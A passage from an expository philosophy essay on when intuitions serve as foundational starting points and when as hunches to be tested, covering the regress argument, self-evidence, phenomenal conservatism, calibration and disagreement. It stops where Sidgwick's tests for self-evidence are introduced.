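# Intuitions as Starting Points and Intuitions as Hunches

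## Two roles an intuition can play

In philosophy and psychology, an intuition is a state in which a claim seems true to someone who has not consciously inferred it from anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) opens with examples: that a square cannot have five sides, that torturing a sentient being for fun is wrong, and that someone would survive if surgeons moved their brain into a new body. At least the first two seem true to most readers as soon as they understand them. In this wide sense, a nurse also has an intuition when she looks at a newborn and senses that the child has an infection before any test has come back.

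People sometimes accept an intuition and reason from it, and sometimes treat it as a lead and look for evidence. English uses the word "intuition" for both. *Skill and Scepticism* (Greve, 2018) reproduces a Collins dictionary entry that lists "a hunch or unjustified belief" next to the philosophers' sense of immediate knowledge. Using one word for both causes trouble in arguments about whether to trust intuition, because a question that is fair to ask the nurse ("what do the tests show?") may make no sense when put to someone who holds that torture is wrong.

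A *starting point* is an intuition that someone accepts without further support and uses as a basis for other beliefs. Philosophers also call such a belief foundational. A *hunch* is an intuition that a claim is probably true, held provisionally until evidence or argument settles the matter.

The entry *Intuition* in the *Encyclopedia of Philosophy* draws a similar line, though it oddly defines a hunch as an unjustified true belief not preceded by inference. It then sets hunches aside as philosophically uninteresting. But doctors and mathematicians have many hunches that turn out false, and a hunch from someone with a good record may have some justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also leaves out the parent who senses that their child is innocent of a crime and the archaeologist who senses where a site lies. As a result, much of the philosophical writing on intuition concerns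 starting points, while psychologists who study experts at work mostly study hunches.

### Inference, justification and defeat

An inference is a step from some beliefs to a further belief based on them. For example, a doctor infers that a patient has an infection from a fever and a raised white cell count. Justification is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold, and it very often comes from an inference.

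People know some things without inferring them from anything else, such as that they have two legs. *Intuition* adds the case of an aircraft spotter who recognises a B-29 bomber on sight but cannot list any feature that identifies it. On one theory the entry describes, the spotter's belief is still justified because of the spotter's training. Justification that does not come from other beliefs is called *non-inferential justification*. Philosophers disagree about whether intuitions can provide it. Those who think they can often argue that chains of reasons have to stop somewhere, which is known as the regress argument.

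Justification can also be provisional. *Prima facie justification* is support that suffices unless something counts against it. If two lines in a drawing look unequal to someone, that person has prima facie justification for believing that they are unequal. A *defeater* is a reason that cancels or weakens this support. Measuring the lines and finding them equal would provide a defeater. So would learning that the drawing is a famous illusion, even before anyone measures the lines. Starting points and hunches are both open to defeat, so even a claim accepted without argument can later be given up.

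### Premises and leads

"Needless suffering is bad" normally serves as a premise. Someone might argue that needless suffering is bad, that a certain way of keeping hens causes a great deal of it, and that farmers therefore have a reason to stop. An opponent will usually deny that the hens suffer or that their suffering is needless, and will rarely ask for a study confirming that needless suffering is bad.

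A nurse's thought that a patient has an infection normally serves as a hunch. The nurse then takes a temperature, sends off blood and calls a doctor. Writing only "it seemed so to me" on the chart would leave the job half done. Likewise, a mathematician who feels sure that a lemma (a minor result that a larger proof needs) is true tries to prove it, perhaps after checking small cases for a counterexample.

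The same claim can play both roles, so subject matter doesn't fix the role, even though the examples above pair morality with starting points and medicine with hunches. *Intuition* illustrates this with "every event has a cause", which it uses to explain a strong sense of intuitive knowledge. In that sense, a person knows a claim intuitively only if the claim is true, the person is justified in believing it, and there are no accepted procedures for resolving doubts about it. For a long time philosophers treated "every event has a cause" as the model case. If an event seemed to have no cause, a believer in the principle would conclude that the cause had not yet been found. Since the rise of quantum theory, the entry reports, some philosophers would argue that the sentence is an empirical hypothesis, which physics may or may not support. The difference is whether anyone has a way to settle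 doubts about the sentence, and the entry expresses doubt that people can know in advance where such procedures will develop. Even "I was in pain", it suggests, might one day lose its special standing if physiologists found the relevant neural process and people began to withdraw the claim whenever the process had not occurred.

The role doesn't depend on how strong the feeling is, either. In *Understanding intuition*, Dörfler and Ackermann (2012) list confidence without apparent evidence among six features of intuitive knowledge that they drew from the research literature. A nurse can be almost certain of an infection and still treat the intuition as a hunch by calling the laboratory to check. And a philosopher may build a theory of personal identity on the claim about the transplanted brain even if they find it only mildly compelling.

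### The empty search

One way to tell which role a claim plays for someone is to ask what they would do if a fair search for support found nothing. A search is fair if it would probably have found support if the claim were true.

Suppose the nurse is right about six times in ten when this feeling comes, and the tests catch nine infections out of ten but wrongly flag one healthy baby in ten. Out of a hundred babies who give the nurse this feeling, sixty have an infection, and the tests miss six of them. Forty are healthy, and the tests clear thirty-six. So of the forty-two babies whom the tests clear, six are ill, which is about 14 percent. A nurse who is still 60 percent confident after a clear result has made a mistake, because the result should have lowered that confidence to about 14 percent.

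Suppose someone looks for a deeper argument that needless suffering is bad, and every argument they find already assumes something of the kind. They have found no support for the claim, but they need not become any less sure of it, because they never accepted it on the assumption that such an argument existed. They would have a defeater, however, if they came to see that the claim conflicted with other things they believed at least as firmly.

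The simpler question of whether someone uses the claim as a premise sorts cases less well, because people often reason from hunches. A mathematician may spend weeks deriving consequences from an unproved lemma to see whether it is worth proving or leads to a contradiction. The mathematician is pursuing the lemma, which means spending time and effort on it without necessarily believing it, and would still lose confidence in it if honest attempts at a proof kept failing.

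The test is rough because it is harder to say how much confidence a person should lose. Proofs are difficult to find even for true lemmas, so a year of failure may only mean that the search was poor, and may warrant only a small drop in confidence. People are also not very good at predicting their own reactions. Some also treat a claim as a starting point when they shouldn't. A nurse who would go on insisting on the infection whatever the laboratory reported is doing this, and colleagues would rightly object, since good tests for infection exist. The empty search shows the role a claim has for a particular person, but not whether the claim deserves that role.

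### Discovery and justification

People easily confuse how someone came to an idea with the case for believing it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave this distinction its standard names in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He observed that actual thinking is vague and fluctuating and often skips steps that a complete argument would need. In his terms, a thinker finds a theorem in the *context of discovery* and supports it publicly in the *context of justification*. He thought epistemology should study the orderly version of the reasoning and leave the real sequence of thoughts to psychologists.

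The stock example is August Kekulé, the German chemist who worked out the structure of benzene. At a celebration in Berlin in 1890, he described dozing by the fire in Ghent while work on a textbook was going badly. He saw atoms dancing in long rows that twisted like snakes, and one snake seized its own tail. He woke and spent the rest of the night working out the consequences. The historian Rocke (2015), in *It Began with a Daydream*, dates the episode to early 1862, if it happened as Kekulé described it.

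The dream provided very little support for a chemical theory. Chemists already knew that a benzene molecule has six carbon and six hydrogen atoms, and the bonding rules of the day allowed more than 200 structures with that formula. The hard part was defending one of them. In 1862 the accepted facts even counted against a ring, because chemists thought that benzene had two isomers (compounds with the same atoms in different arrangements) and that a relative of benzene with only five carbons existed.

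Research in 1863 and 1864 showed that these findings were errors. By 1864 it was beginning to look as though benzene had only one form, as did any compound made by replacing one of its hydrogens, while compounds with two replacements generally had three forms. A symmetrical ring of six carbons explains this pattern. All six positions are alike, so one replacement can produce only one compound. Two replacements can sit next to each other, with one carbon between them, or directly opposite, which makes three. Kekulé argued from this kind of evidence in a short paper in January 1865 and did not mention the dream. The paper was still hesitant, and he made the full case in a longer one in 1866.

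Some scholars doubt that the dream ever took place, and one has called Kekulé a fraud. Rocke is inclined to believe the story, partly because nobody in 1890 was disputing Kekulé's priority, so he had nothing to gain by lying, but concedes that no one can document a private mental event. Even if Kekulé invented the dream, this would make no difference to the theory, because benzene would still have the same number of isomers. Kekulé seems to have agreed. In a passage quoted in Hafner's *August Kekulé* (1979), he urged his audience to learn to dream, but warned them against publishing their dreams before the waking intellect had examined them.

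An author can therefore leave a hunch like Kekulé's out of the finished argument, but not a starting point. Someone who argues from the premise that needless suffering is bad has to state it, because the conclusion does not follow without it. Philosophers criticize starting points much more than hunches partly because starting points appear in the published argument, where an opponent can ask what justifies them.

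Philosophers of science have disagreed for decades about Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, discusses a "lean" version due to Paul Hoyningen-Huene, which separates the question of how someone came to accept a claim from the question of whether it is justified. Aufrecht argues that Reichenbach meant something narrower. According to Aufrecht, his context of justification was a tidied description of a scientist's reasoning, which could still contain logical errors, and criticising that reasoning was a separate task of philosophy. Arabatzis, in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery and the context of justification*, goes further and denies that the two contexts can be fully separated.

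The lean version is the useful one for intuitions. Where an idea came from and whether it is right are different questions, but the answer to the first can bear on the second. A chemist learns almost nothing about benzene from the fact that an idea came from a dream about snakes, but a doctor may well learn something about a baby from the fact that an impression came from a nurse who has looked after thousands of newborns.

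### The state and the claim

"Intuition" is ambiguous in a second way, independent of the two roles. It can mean the mental state of finding something intuitive, as in "Her intuition came suddenly," or the claim that the person finds intuitive, as in "Her intuition is false."

Philosophers disagree about what sort of state an intuition is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main options. David Lewis thought intuitions are simply opinions. Peter van Inwagen suggested that some are tendencies that make a belief attractive without leading a person to accept it. George Bealer took them to be a distinctive kind of conscious episode in which a claim comes to seem true, as a law of logic may after a moment's thought. Timothy Williamson reports finding in himself only an inclination to believe.

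The best evidence against identifying the state with belief comes from paradoxes. In a paradox, several claims each seem true but cannot all be true. Someone who works out which claim is false and stops believing it often finds that it still seems true. Greve makes the same point with an imagined experiment on the café wall illusion, a figure in which parallel grey lines look tilted. One subject answers at once that the lines are not parallel. Another suspects a trick, compares each line with the next from end to end, and answers that they are parallel. The lines still look tilted to both subjects, even though their judgements differ.

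After tests find nothing wrong, the nurse may still feel that something is wrong with the baby, and that feeling is not in itself a failing. But the results should change how confident the nurse is and what the nurse does next.

A survey in which most people share an intuition is evidence about who has that intuition and how common it is. To treat the survey as evidence that the intuition is true, we need a further reason to think that people who have it tend to be right. It is easy to ask for such a reason when the intuition is a prediction, but much harder to make sense of one when the intuition expresses a norm.

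### From certainty to guesswork

In the seventeenth century, René Descartes used "intuition" in a narrower sense that excluded hunches. In the third of his *Rules For The Direction of The Mind*, he tells the inquirer to set aside both what other people have thought and "what we ourselves conjecture", and to rely only on intuition and deduction. His examples of things that anyone can intuit are that he exists, that he is thinking, that three lines bound a triangle and that a single surface bounds a sphere. Paul (2022), in *Cartesian intuition*, reads him as holding that an intuition is a clear and distinct perception by the intellect, which takes in its whole content at once, compels assent and cannot be false. Paul also stresses that Descartes distinguishes the perception from the assent, so he already had the distinction between a seeming and a judgement. An intuition of this kind is an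 ideal starting point because it needs no further support and deduction carries its certainty forward.

The other sense owes much to the study of perception. Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, held that people learn to see and feel objects in space through what he called unconscious inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* gives one of his examples. Someone who touches a table with two fingers and feels a grain of sand under each believes there are two grains. If the same person puts the two fingers together with a grain between them, the nerves may produce the same sensations, yet the person believes there is one grain. The sensations alone do not determine the number of grains, so the mind also draws on what it knows about the position of the fingers. In his 1878 address *The Facts of Perception*, Helmholtz described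 sensations as signs that need not resemble the things they stand for. He held that people infer, by a kind of induction, that surrounding objects go on existing while they are not attending to them, because they have been able to look again whenever they wished. Illusions occur when inferences of this kind go wrong.

The psychology chapter *We Know More Than We Can Tell* credits Helmholtz, and after him the twentieth-century psychologist Egon Brunswik, with separating intuition from certainty, and notes that David Hume and others had anticipated them. Its working definition of an intuition is a feeling that rests on long experience, comes quickly to mind, and has reasons the person is not conscious of. On this account, a physician's hunch begins a deliberate search for what is wrong with the patient. An inference may well lie behind the hunch, but the physician did not make it consciously,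 so the hunch still counts as an intuition in the wide sense. The narrower definitions hardly overlap. Descartes would not have called the physician's hunch an intuition, because it can be mistaken. His own certainty that a triangle has three sides does not fit the psychologists' definition, because he did not need long experience of triangles to reach it.

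## Arguments for and against resting beliefs on intuition

Descartes could start from intuitions because he thought they could not be false. Hardly any philosophers believe this now, so anyone who accepts a claim without argument and reasons from it needs another justification. The usual one begins with a problem about reasons in general.

### The regress of reasons

In the argument about keeping hens, an opponent can ask why anyone should believe that the hens suffer needlessly, or that needless suffering is bad, and can then question the answers too. The regress argument generalises from exchanges like this one:

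1. An inference justifies its conclusion only if the person who draws it is justified in believing its premises.
2. If those premises rest on inference too, the person must also be justified in believing the premises behind them, and so on.
3. A chain of reasons like this must stop somewhere, circle back to a belief already used, or run on without end.
4. If it stops at a belief the person is not justified in holding, whatever rests on that belief is unjustified as well.
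5. So if inference justifies any belief at all, the chain behind that belief stops at something justified without inference, or circles back, or never ends.

Foundationalists hold that chains of reasons stop at beliefs with non-inferential justification. Coherentists hold that beliefs can support one another, so a chain may circle back on itself if the beliefs fit together closely enough. Infinitists, of whom Peter Klein is the best known, hold that a justified person has a further reason available for every reason they give.

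Few philosophers accept infinitism. People do not seem to have endless reasons for believing that they have two legs, and it is unclear how endless reasons would help justify the belief. Each link in the chain shows only that one belief is justified if the next one is, which could be true of every link even if none of the beliefs were justified. The main difficulty for coherentism is that a well-made novel is coherent too, so experience must help identify the true story. Huemer (2005) points out in the chapter *Moral Knowledge* that coherentism gives critics of intuition no advantage. A coherentist who can give perception special weight could probably do the same for intuition, and moral beliefs can support each other as well as any other beliefs can.

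Even if foundationalism is right, the regress argument does not show that intuitions are among the foundations. An empiricist, who thinks that all substantive knowledge of the world comes from the senses, can say that every chain of reasons ends in something seen, heard or felt. The first of Huemer's two examples against this view compares "nothing is both green and red" with "nothing is both green and a million miles long". Nobody has observed an exception to either, so if observation were the only support, the two claims should be about equally secure. But it is easy to imagine finding a green object a million miles long, while it would be senseless even to look for one that was red and green all over. Some empiricists answer that the first claim is true by definition. Huemer replies that nobody has produced definitions of "red" and "green" that imply it.

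Huemer's other example is logic. Most people can tell that "Socrates is a man" and "all men are mortal" together entail "Socrates is mortal". If someone defends this by citing a rule that all inferences of this form are valid, they have to infer that the rule covers this case, and that inference needs defending too. At some point a person has to see that a conclusion follows. A critic can say that people need only a disposition to infer correctly, without knowing any rules. Huemer answers that people do know some rules of logic, and that this knowledge still needs explaining.

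Logic is probably the best case for resting beliefs on intuition, because critics of intuition need logic for their own arguments. This defense doesn't easily extend to moral principles or to verdicts about hypothetical cases, such as those about surgeons, and philosophers have offered several accounts of what could justify them.

### Self-evidence

The oldest account of how intuitions justify beliefs appeals to understanding. John Locke wrote that a person who understands the terms of a self-evident proposition assents to it for its own sake. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* presents Robert Audi's modern version. A proposition is self-evident if it is true, an adequate understanding of it is enough to justify believing it, and anyone who believes it on the basis of that understanding knows it.

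A self-evident claim need not be obvious. One of Audi's examples is that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild, which may sound false until one thinks of a woman carrying a child for her daughter. Some obvious claims are also not self-evident. It is obviously wrong to encourage children to smoke, but the philosopher Sarah McGrath observes that someone could understand this claim perfectly and not be justified in believing it, since they might know nothing about what smoking does.

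This account excludes hunches. A nurse understands the sentence "this baby has an infection" equally well whether the baby is ill or healthy, so understanding the sentence cannot support her belief that it is true. The account also excludes every false claim, so people cannot always tell whether a claim is self-evident or only seems to be. Many logicians once found it obvious that for every property there is a set of exactly the things that have it. Bertrand Russell showed that this was false by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself if and only if it was not.

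In *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, Stratton-Lake (2016) objects that understanding is the wrong kind of thing to justify a belief. If someone asks why a person believes that pleasure is better than agony, "because I understand it" is a very odd answer. He allows that understanding may be enough for claims that are true by meaning alone, such as that a vixen is female. But most moral principles are not like that, and understanding one is no evidence that it is true. The moral philosophers Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore denied principles that other philosophers called self-evident, and it is hard to believe that they failed to understand those principles.

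Stratton-Lake proposes that a self-evident truth is one that a clear intuition is enough to justify. He then points out that the intuition provides all the justification, and recommends that philosophers stop talking about self-evidence. Audi has moved some way towards this view. According to Bedke, Audi now describes adequate understanding as a direct grasp of what makes a proposition true, and says that it tends to produce an intuition.

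### Rational intuition

In *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy*, George Bealer starts only from seemings that present their content as necessary, which he calls "rational intuitions." People expect a house to fall when someone digs away the ground beneath it, but it does not seem to them that the house *must* fall, since it could conceivably stay where it is. Bealer calls this a physical intuition. By contrast, when people consider whether a true claim could also be untrue, it seems to them that it could not.

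Bealer also separates intuitions from hunches. A student in a logic exam may have a hunch that a formula is a logical truth, which is a different experience from the formula coming to seem true as the student thinks about it. In another of his examples, someone guessing which hand holds a coin may have a hunch that it is in the left, but the hunch disappears as soon as they see the coin in the right. Intuitions often survive such corrections. For example, the claim that every property has a set still seems true to Bealer, even though it leads to a paradox.

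This excludes the nurse's hunch, because it does not seem to the nurse that the baby was necessarily ill. But it does not exclude everything that people treat as a hunch, because Bealer is distinguishing two kinds of mental state rather than two roles that a claim can play. A mathematician's sense that a lemma is true may fit Bealer's description exactly, and the mathematician will still look for a proof.

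Bealer (1999), in *A Theory of the A Priori*, argues that the mere fact that intuitions are reliable would not explain why something's seeming necessary is evidence that it is true. He imagines a creature that guesses correctly about extremely hard necessary truths because superior beings on a distant planet, of whom it knows nothing, influence its guesses by telepathy. Bealer thinks that even if a law of nature guarantees that the creature's guesses are right, guessing that a theorem is true gives it no reason to believe the theorem.

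Bealer concludes that a basic source of evidence needs a necessary connection to the truth. Roughly, if people in good enough cognitive conditions built a theory from the claims the source supports, the theory would necessarily be right about whether most of those claims are true or false. He thinks intuition has this connection because of what it is to possess a concept. For example, a person who fully possesses the concept of knowledge would, in good enough conditions, have mostly correct intuitions about which cases are knowledge.

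The guessing creature also helps explain how hunches can become evidence. If it could check some of its guesses and found that they were always right, it would have a good reason to trust the next one. Bealer's theory allows for this, because a source that is not basic still provides evidence if it is reliable according to the best theory built on experience and intuition. A nurse's hunches can be evidence in this way, but only after someone has checked the nurse's record.

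Bealer's account establishes less than it may seem to. He concedes that people may approach the required conditions only by working together over generations, although he thinks they come close for elementary claims. Sarch (2010), in *Bealer and the autonomy of philosophy*, argues that even if Bealer is right about concepts, it does not follow that critical reflection on intuitions can answer the central questions of philosophy. Bedke objects that theories tying intuition to competence with concepts imply that people who disagree about a moral principle after careful thought do not fully grasp the concepts involved, as if they had denied that vixens are female. That seems wrong for most moral disagreements.

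### Phenomenal conservatism

Michael Huemer's account is the most generous. In *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism*, Huemer (2007) holds that if a claim p seems true to a person S, and there are no defeaters, then S "thereby has at least some degree of justification for believing that p". The principle applies equally to perception, memory, introspection and intuition. The word "thereby" means that the seeming itself provides the justification, so S does not have to infer p from the fact that p seems true. Huemer added "some degree" to an earlier version because a weak and wavering appearance does not fully justify a belief.

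The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, also by Huemer, distinguishes rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a measurement of the lines in an illusion. An undercutting defeater is evidence that an appearance is a poor guide, as when someone learns that a red lamp is shining on an object that looks red.

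Phenomenal conservatism implies that many hunches have some justification. A bare guess about a coin has none, because neither outcome seems true to the guesser. But it may well seem to an experienced nurse that a baby is ill, and the principle then gives the nurse some justification for believing it. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because that justification may be far too weak to settle the matter, and the nurse still has good reason to order tests. But since the principle supports both hunches and starting points, it cannot explain why it is reasonable to stop looking for support only for the latter.

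Critics object that phenomenal conservatism is too permissive. Peter Markie imagines someone who looks at a walnut tree and, because of a brain malfunction, finds that it seems to have been planted on April 24, 1914. Michael Tooley imagines someone to whom it just seems that a certain religion is true and that they should kill everyone who rejects it. If these people have no defeaters, phenomenal conservatism implies that they have some justification for what they believe.

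Huemer replies that any real person would have defeaters. People know that nobody can tell a tree's planting date by looking at it, and that religions conflict and usually depend on upbringing. If we imagine a person who knows none of this, the case becomes so strange that our reaction to it may be a reaction to ordinary fanatics. He adds that a belief with terrible consequences may need much more than "some" justification before anyone acts on it.

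The reply works well for real people, but it accepts that the isolated fanatic has some justification, and many philosophers find this hard to believe. Stratton-Lake borrows another example from Markie that is harder to dismiss. Suppose someone who barely understands a proposition has a brain implant that makes it seem true without improving their understanding. They seem no more justified in believing it than before. If that is right, a seeming gives a belief its usual support only when it comes from an adequate understanding of the claim.

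In an everyday example from Susanna Siegel, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry, and this belief makes his face look angry to her. She does not know that the belief has affected what she sees. Under phenomenal conservatism, the look of his face now gives her some justification for the belief that produced it. Some defenders of the view reply that Jill is irrational even though her belief is now rational. Others reply that she has some justification but is still to blame. Neither reply removes the worry that a prejudice could produce the appearances that seem to support it.

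Huemer's main argument for phenomenal conservatism is that denying it is self-defeating. People generally believe things because they seem true or follow from other things that seem true. A belief is justified only if the person holds it for a reason that supports it. Someone who knows good scientific arguments for evolution but accepts it only because a tarot reader endorsed it is not justified in believing it. So if seemings justify nothing, no belief is justified, including the belief that phenomenal conservatism is false.

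Huemer's argument may not work against Laurence BonJour's theory, which accepts introspection and intuition as sources of justification but does not treat perceptual appearances as enough by themselves. The theory can therefore count the intuitions that support it. Huemer answers that such a restriction must mark a relevant difference between seemings and must also affect why people believe things. For example, people believe that 1 + 2 = 3 because it seems true, and would believe it even without the concept of necessity. But a condition may be needed for justification without being part of anyone's reason for believing, much as a match needs oxygen to light even though striking it is what lights it. Mizrahi (2014) contends in *Phenomenal Conservatism and Self-defeat Arguments* that rival theories can construct similar arguments in their own favour. Hasan argues in *Phenomenal conservatism,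 classical foundationalism, and internalist justification* that the argument fails against classical foundationalism. At most, Huemer's argument seems to show that some seemings justify beliefs, which is much weaker than his principle.

### The demand for calibration

Robert Cummins thinks philosophers should give up on intuition altogether and treat it as "epistemologically valueless". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* reconstructs his argument:

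1. A source of evidence can justify a belief only if there is independent reason to think the source reliable.
2. There is no independent reason to think that intuitions are reliable.
3. So intuitions do not justify anyone in believing what seems true to them.

The first premise is plausible for instruments. An astronomer can check a new telescope by pointing it at a distant tower, then walking over to see whether the tower looks as it did through the lens. But if the premise applies to every source, the perception used to check the telescope must also be checked against another source, and that source against yet another. Either nobody is justified in believing anything, in which case the argument is not specifically about intuition, or some sources can justify beliefs without being checked first, in which case the first premise is false.

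The second premise is harder to attack. Nobody can check by eyesight whether the person in an imaginary case has knowledge. Huemer replies in *Moral Knowledge* that people do check their intuitions, by asking whether others share them and whether they fit with other intuitions. He adds that nobody has checked memory without relying on memory, either.

Intuitions are still harder to check than perceptions. Someone who doubts that a table is real can touch it or see whether it holds a glass. We check intuitions about imaginary cases mostly against other intuitions, which may share the same faults. But this does not show that intuition is worthless.

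The demand for calibration is fair when an independent check exists. The laboratory results do not depend on the nurse's feeling, so comparing the two over many babies would show how often the feeling is right.

### The argument from unreliability

A more modest critic does not ask for a certificate in advance, and only objects to sources that we have reason to distrust:

1. A person is not justified in believing something solely on the basis of a source that they have undefeated reason to think unreliable.
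2. We have undefeated reason to think that intuitions, or intuitions of some particular type, are unreliable.
3. So beliefs that rest solely on those intuitions are not justified.

An earlier version required that the source actually be reliable. Many philosophers reject that requirement because of a thought experiment about an evil demon who deceives people with experiences exactly like ours. The victims seem as justified in their beliefs as we are in ours, even though their senses are unreliable. The version above avoids this problem, since the victims have no reason to suspect the demon.

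Most of the dispute is about the second premise. To support it, a critic needs many cases in which an intuition turned out to be false. *Intuition* argues that intuitions rarely conflict directly with other sources, because perception rarely bears on the claims philosophers find intuitive, and that indirect conflicts with scientific theories must also be rare. Some of these conflicts are important, however. For example, it once seemed obvious that a given line has exactly one parallel through any point outside it, but modern physics describes space with a geometry in which this can fail.

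Paradoxes show, without help from science, that some intuitions are false. But when five intuitive claims cannot all be true, only one of them may be false, so even within a paradox four out of five intuitions could be correct. Most intuitions are also not part of any known paradox.

Critics also cite psychological experiments in which people make predictable mistakes about logic and probability. Bealer replies that the experimenters were not studying rational intuitions and did not check whether the answers seemed necessary to their subjects or were just guesses. This is a reasonable complaint about particular experiments, but defining intuition more narrowly leaves us knowing less about how often it is right. Bealer also says that no experiment could confirm or refute the connection he proposes between intuition and truth, because it concerns ideal conditions. If so, the connection gives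 little reassurance to people in ordinary conditions who wonder whether to trust a particular intuition.

### The argument from disagreement

Other people's intuitions can provide a defeater too:

1. If someone learns that an equally competent person who understands a claim equally well has the opposite intuition, they should suspend judgement or become less confident.
2. Equally competent people have opposite intuitions about many philosophical claims.
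3. So for those claims, having an intuition is not enough to justify a firm belief.

Richard Feldman supports the first premise with a perceptual example. Two people with equally good eyesight look at the same scene, and one seems to see something that the other does not. Feldman thinks both should withhold judgement once they have compared notes and each knows that the other is honest.

Suppose that two people each answer a type of yes-or-no question correctly eight times in ten, that their errors are independent, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. The probability that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, and the reverse is equally probable, so if they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. The probability that both are right is 0.64 and the probability that both are wrong is 0.04, so if they agree, their shared answer is about 94 percent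 likely to be true.

Agreement is this valuable only if people are better than chance and do not share the same errors. Bealer calls people's broad agreement about elementary concrete cases one of the most impressive general facts about human cognition. But a shared bias would also produce agreement, so agreement alone cannot show that intuitions are reliable.

Defenders mostly attack the second premise. Philosophers constantly disagree about theories, but they can still share the same intuitions. In one well-known example, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy one and transplanting the organs. Many philosophers who think the best action is always the one with the best consequences admit that killing the healthy patient *seems* wrong. They reject the intuition because they find their theory more convincing. Bedke adds that many moral disputes are really about facts. Two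 people who disagree about boiling lobsters alive may agree that pain is bad and disagree only about whether lobsters feel it.

How much people's intuitions differ is a question for surveys, and armchair impressions of agreement are weak evidence. Even where people do disagree, the argument from disagreement has limited scope. Disagreement about one claim does not undermine an intuition that nobody is known to dispute. And if someone sincerely denied that 2 + 2 = 4, it would be reasonable to suspect that they had misunderstood, but it would be arrogant to suspect the same of a thoughtful opponent in ethics.

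Persistent disagreement is most damaging to the older idea that anyone who understands a self-evident claim will assent to it. Audi avoids this difficulty by allowing that people can understand a self-evident claim and be justified in believing it without believing it. But his account doesn't settle which of two reflective people with opposite intuitions is right. Sidgwick took disagreement seriously enough to make its absence among experts one of his tests for self-evidence.

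### How far the self-undermining reply reaches

Defenders of intuition reply to all these arguments that the critic either condemns perception and memory along with intuition or relies on intuition to support the premises. *Intuition* turns this reply into two requirements. An argument against intuition in particular should not apply equally to other sources the critic accepts, and its premises should not depend on the kind of intuition under attack.

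The first requirement defeats Cummins's argument in its general form. It is much less effective against the arguments from unreliability and disagreement, which are compatible with trusting a source until there is specific evidence against it. We have such evidence against perception in a hall of mirrors but not in good light, and intuition may likewise be reliable on some subjects and unreliable on others.

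The second requirement is more far-reaching. It is hard to see, for example, how anyone could establish by observation that a person should not rely on a source they have reason to think unreliable. People accept this principle because it seems right, or because it fits what seems right about particular cases. A critic who rejects all intuitions therefore loses the usual reason for accepting a principle that the argument needs.

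Bealer develops a detailed version of this reply against followers of the American philosopher W. V. Quine. He attributes three principles to them. The first is that only experience and observation count as evidence. The second is that a theory is justified only if it belongs to the simplest overall theory that explains the evidence. The third is that this simplest theory consists of the natural sciences, with the logic and mathematics they need. Together, these imply that only claims in the natural sciences are justified. But the principles contain words such as "justified" and "evidence", which do not occur in the simplest formulation of the sciences. Quineans cannot introduce these words by definition, because they also hold that the sciences, in that formulation, have no place for claims about what words mean. By their own standard, the three principles are therefore unjustified. Bealer's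 remedy is to keep the second and third principles but count intuitions as evidence alongside experience.

The argument is a serious problem for an empiricist who accepts all three principles in this strict form. It has less force against someone who thinks the study of evidence is a science, or who adopts the principles as a policy without claiming to know they are true.

A critic may also borrow the defender's intuitions for the sake of argument. If intuitions count as evidence, and together they imply that intuitions should not count, the defender has a problem whether or not the critic accepts any of them. *Intuition* responds that the critic still needs some justification for the rules of inference the argument uses, and may end up with no justified theory of knowledge at all. That would be a serious problem for a critic who wants to replace philosophy with science, but not for one who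 only wants to show that the defender's position is unstable. *Intuition* also admits that an argument can undermine itself in this way and still be sound, so the self-undermining reply shows only that certain critics could not be justified in believing their conclusion, not that the conclusion is false.

The reply does not apply to narrower criticisms. A critic can rely on intuitions about evidence while doubting intuitions about far-fetched moral cases, just as someone can use a ruler to show that their eyes have misjudged the lengths of two lines. Debunking arguments, which try to explain why people have a certain intuition without assuming that it is true, can also be narrow.

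### Defending intuition by intuition

If critics of intuition have to rely on it, so do its defenders. BonJour and Bealer point to claims that people seem justified in believing simply because they find them intuitive, such as elementary truths of logic. But if people know that these beliefs are justified, they know it by intuition. Phenomenal conservatism does not help, since philosophers accept it largely because it fits their intuitions about who is justified in believing what. One of Huemer's reasons for accepting it is that it "just seems right."

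Arguments of this kind look suspicious, since nobody would accept a crystal ball's own answer as evidence that it is reliable. *Intuition* replies that if circular support is never acceptable, then no one can defend perception or memory either. If it is sometimes acceptable, critics have not explained why it should be unacceptable for intuition.

The second half of this reply is weak, since the owner of the crystal ball could say the same. The entry also suggests that intuition has an advantage over seeing and remembering, because an intuition can tell a person what justifies a belief and they never do. But being able to endorse itself does not make a source more trustworthy, since a fraudulent oracle could do the same. A better reason for treating intuition differently from crystal balls is that people can do without crystal balls and can see for themselves that the predictions fail, but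 they cannot reason at all without accepting that some conclusions follow from some premises.

Some circular tests are better than others. In *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism*, Huemer supports the claim that appearances are mostly accurate by going through some of his own. It seems to him that there is a table here and that 2 + 2 = 4, and he finds that both are true. This test could hardly have failed, because he uses each appearance to confirm itself. Comparing many intuitions with each other is a better test, since they may conflict, as the intuitions about sets did. Passing it gives the intuitions some support, but they could be consistent and still wrong.

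Defenders of intuition can therefore keep using some intuitions as premises without first proving that intuition is reliable, and the arguments above give them no reason to abandon all intuitions. But this does not protect every intuition equally. Stratton-Lake says he knows that pleasure is better than agony, but does not claim to know that it is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. His trolley intuition may justify a belief, but the case omits many details, such as why the people are on the tracks.

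A critic can fairly ask what would count against a particular intuition and whether competent people reject it. With a hunch, the critic can also ask for a track record. The nurse cannot reply that asking for one would lead to doubts about perception, memory and logic, because checking a hunch against a laboratory result relies on all three without questioning them.

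## How to examine an intuition used as a starting point

Someone who uses a claim as a starting point can't support it with anything more basic, but they can still examine it. They can work out exactly what it means, consider whether it still seems true on reflection, look for conflicts with other things they accept, find out who denies it, and ask what made them find it intuitive.

### Sidgwick's four tests

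Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, turned most of these checks into tests for claims that seem self-evident. A claim passes if:

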